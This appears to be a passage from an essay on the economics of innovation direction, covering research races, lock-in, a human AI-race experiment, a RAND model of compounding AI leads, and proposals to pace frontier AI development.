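Each company does better by working on A, whatever the other does. So both work on A and expect $30 million each, although they would expect $50 million each if both worked on B.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify this as a general problem, in which firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries. They also find that some difficult inventions attract firms, because a firm may be able to keep more of their value.

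Patents and prizes may not solve the problem. Doubling the reward for both designs in the example would change nothing. The government would have to cut the reward for A below $50 million before a company would stay with B even if its rival also stayed with B. To work out that figure, the government would need to know what B would be worth. Bryan and Lemus show that a good policy must account for inventions that people could have made but did not. In another version of their abstract, reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2017), they add that the usual policies can be worse than leaving the market alone.

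Rivals can also crowd into the most rewarding field. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example in which two researchers have two rounds to solve two problems. Suppose the problems are worth $300 million and $100 million. One researcher working on a problem has a 37.5% chance of solving it in a round, and two have a combined 50% chance.

If both researchers start on the bigger problem, the expected total is $250 million. If they split up for the first round, the expected total is about $255 million, because they duplicate less work and can still turn to the bigger problem later. But when one has chosen the bigger problem, the other expects $125 million from joining in and only about $90 million from taking the smaller one. Both therefore choose the bigger problem, even though part of what the second researcher gains is taken from the first.

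The loss in this example is only about 2%. In a version with many fields and researchers who cannot switch fields, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the loss can be much larger when switching fields is possible but costly. Stronger patents would not help, because researchers in the model already receive the full value of what they discover, but subsidies for less profitable fields might. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, inventors neglect alternatives because others will collect the later rewards.

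The two papers describe different problems. Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects freely and do not duplicate each other's work. Under those assumptions, the crowding may not occur.

Crowding does not necessarily prevent later work in the neglected field. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the less popular problems remain available to later researchers and are no harder than before. The race between designs A and B is more damaging because the winner keeps the market permanently. If progress in the popular field also made further work there easier, crowding could lead to lock-in.

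The Covid-19 pandemic let economists measure some of this. Companies could try existing drugs against the virus, develop new compounds or work on vaccines. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall estimated in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* that between January and June 2020 the best allocation would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. When they assumed that firms earned the full social value of their inventions, 10.2% of the vaccine gap remained, which they attributed to racing, so low rewards were the bigger problem. These estimates come from a model of a few months in an emergency, so they are weak evidence about races that last for decades.

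### Falling behind

In theory, a laggard may either give up or take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who each chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

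The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds nearly twice as high in the main analyses. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but the evidence for this is weak, since the difference was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

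Players who began unsafely also tended to continue that way. The first choice may have influenced later ones, or it may have revealed what sort of player each person was. The data cannot separate these two explanations, just as a record of adoptions cannot separate the influence of earlier adoptions from the quality of the technology.

If people do copy a rival's risks, an investment that alarms a rival could make the rival's programme more dangerous as well as more likely to succeed. However, the setback in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results do not show how people would behave if a disaster threatened both players.

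### When does a lead last?

A rival's chances also depend on whether an early lead grows or shrinks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs competing in advanced AI. The leader has better technology, uses more AI and has more of the hardware needed to run it. The rival can copy and catch up, but the leader's advantages can reinforce one another. Developers learn from wider use how to improve the technology, and the income from that use pays for more hardware.

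Suppose the leader's advantages in technology and in use would each shrink by 20% a year if nothing reinforced them. If each advantage also adds 10% of its own size to the other every year, both shrink by about 10% a year and halve in about seven years. If each adds 30%, both grow by about 10% a year and double in about seven years. In general, the gap widens if the product of the two reinforcing rates exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage.

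The size of the lead does not affect whether it grows. In Arthur's model, a technology must get a certain distance ahead before later buyers follow it, but here even a tiny advantage grows if the feedback is strong enough. In Sytsma's simulations, the blocs moved back towards equality in about 20% of runs, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mostly made the outcomes of the other runs more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the leader became a hundred times richer within twenty years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

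Sytsma drew the model's inputs at random from wide ranges, so these percentages are not forecasts. One input, the effect of a technological lead on its own growth, ranged from shrinking the lead by 30% a year to growing it by 50%. More than half of that range makes the lead grow by itself, which largely explains why so few runs converged.

The timing results are more useful, since they compare policies under the same assumptions. Once the leader was five times richer, the follower in Sytsma's model restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research and expansion. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where better AI did not directly speed up further AI progress, but in only 12% of cases where it did. Acting earlier was usually more effective. But the model assumes that AI systems stay under control, so it does not count the danger that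 a faster race might add.

### Combining rivalry with lock-in

Sytsma's model has both rivalry and self-reinforcing leads, but only one technology. Arthur's has two technologies but no rival developers. To show how a race affects the alternatives, a model would need

- at least two developers and two technologies, and the possibility that nobody develops either
- costs and skills that depend on how much people have used each technology, including any knowledge the technologies share
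- rivals who see some of each other's progress and respond to it
- a risk of harm that depends on which technology people use, as well as on how advanced it is

We can extend the race between designs A and B to include part of this. Suppose the first design to arrive becomes permanent with probability k. Otherwise, people switch to B when it arrives, and A earns only $20 million in the two years before that.

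If the other company is working on B, working on A is worth $(20 + 40k) million and working on B is worth $50 million. If the other company is working on A, also working on A is worth $30 million and working on B is worth $100(1 − k) million.

| Chance that the first design becomes permanent | What the companies develop |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | B |
| Between 70% and 75% | Both A or both B, depending on what each expects of the other |
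| Above 75% | A |

Rivalry leads the companies to the worse design only if lock-in is strong enough. A government might therefore get a better result by weakening lock-in than by trying to end the competition. If compatible equipment reduced k from 80% to 60%, both companies would switch to B without any subsidy. Stronger rivalry strengthens lock-in when it makes people adopt a technology sooner and build more around it.

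How much our investment in A harms B's chances depends on what a rival will do. If the rival is bound to develop A and A would then become permanent, developing A ourselves does little extra harm. If the rival is undecided, our investment in A may lead it to abandon B, which would harm B's chances more than our spending alone. Investing in B could also draw the rival towards B.

### Pacing AI development

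In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. An open letter with more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

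Companies face the objection about rivals here too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable.

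| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | Differs between companies | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

When one company slows down, the others reduce the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. One company's restraint helps, but it achieves only about 27% of what the common rule would. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between the rows is more informative than the figures. If the risk from racing were 25%, the common rule would cut it to about 4%.

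On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model suggests that such an agreement would leave most of the danger in place. In the model, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it would fall to about 4%.

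None of this work considers whether a slowdown would entrench today's kind of AI. Gan's common rule almost stops research on more capable systems and shifts the computing power to customers, whose share rises from 45% to about 95%. Total computing power keeps doubling every six months. People would therefore have more than five years to build their work around systems much like today's. That may be good if those systems are safe, but it could make them harder to replace if a safer design appeared later.

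A slowdown could also help alternatives by giving their developers time to catch up before the leading approach becomes more entrenched. Whether it did would depend on what the rule covered. A limit on all capability research would hold back the alternatives too, while a limit on large language models alone would encourage companies to switch, possibly to designs that safety researchers understand less well. Fudenberg and Koh's safe level is a single number, but what researchers know about making one design safe might not apply to another.

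As a compromise, regulators could limit the scale of every approach, allow small projects on alternatives to continue under that limit, and require safety research on a new approach before anyone scaled it up. This would partly answer the critics, since a newcomer could still develop a rival approach while the established companies were restrained. It would be harder to enforce than a limit on one well-known kind of system, because regulators would have to recognise an important new approach while it was still small.
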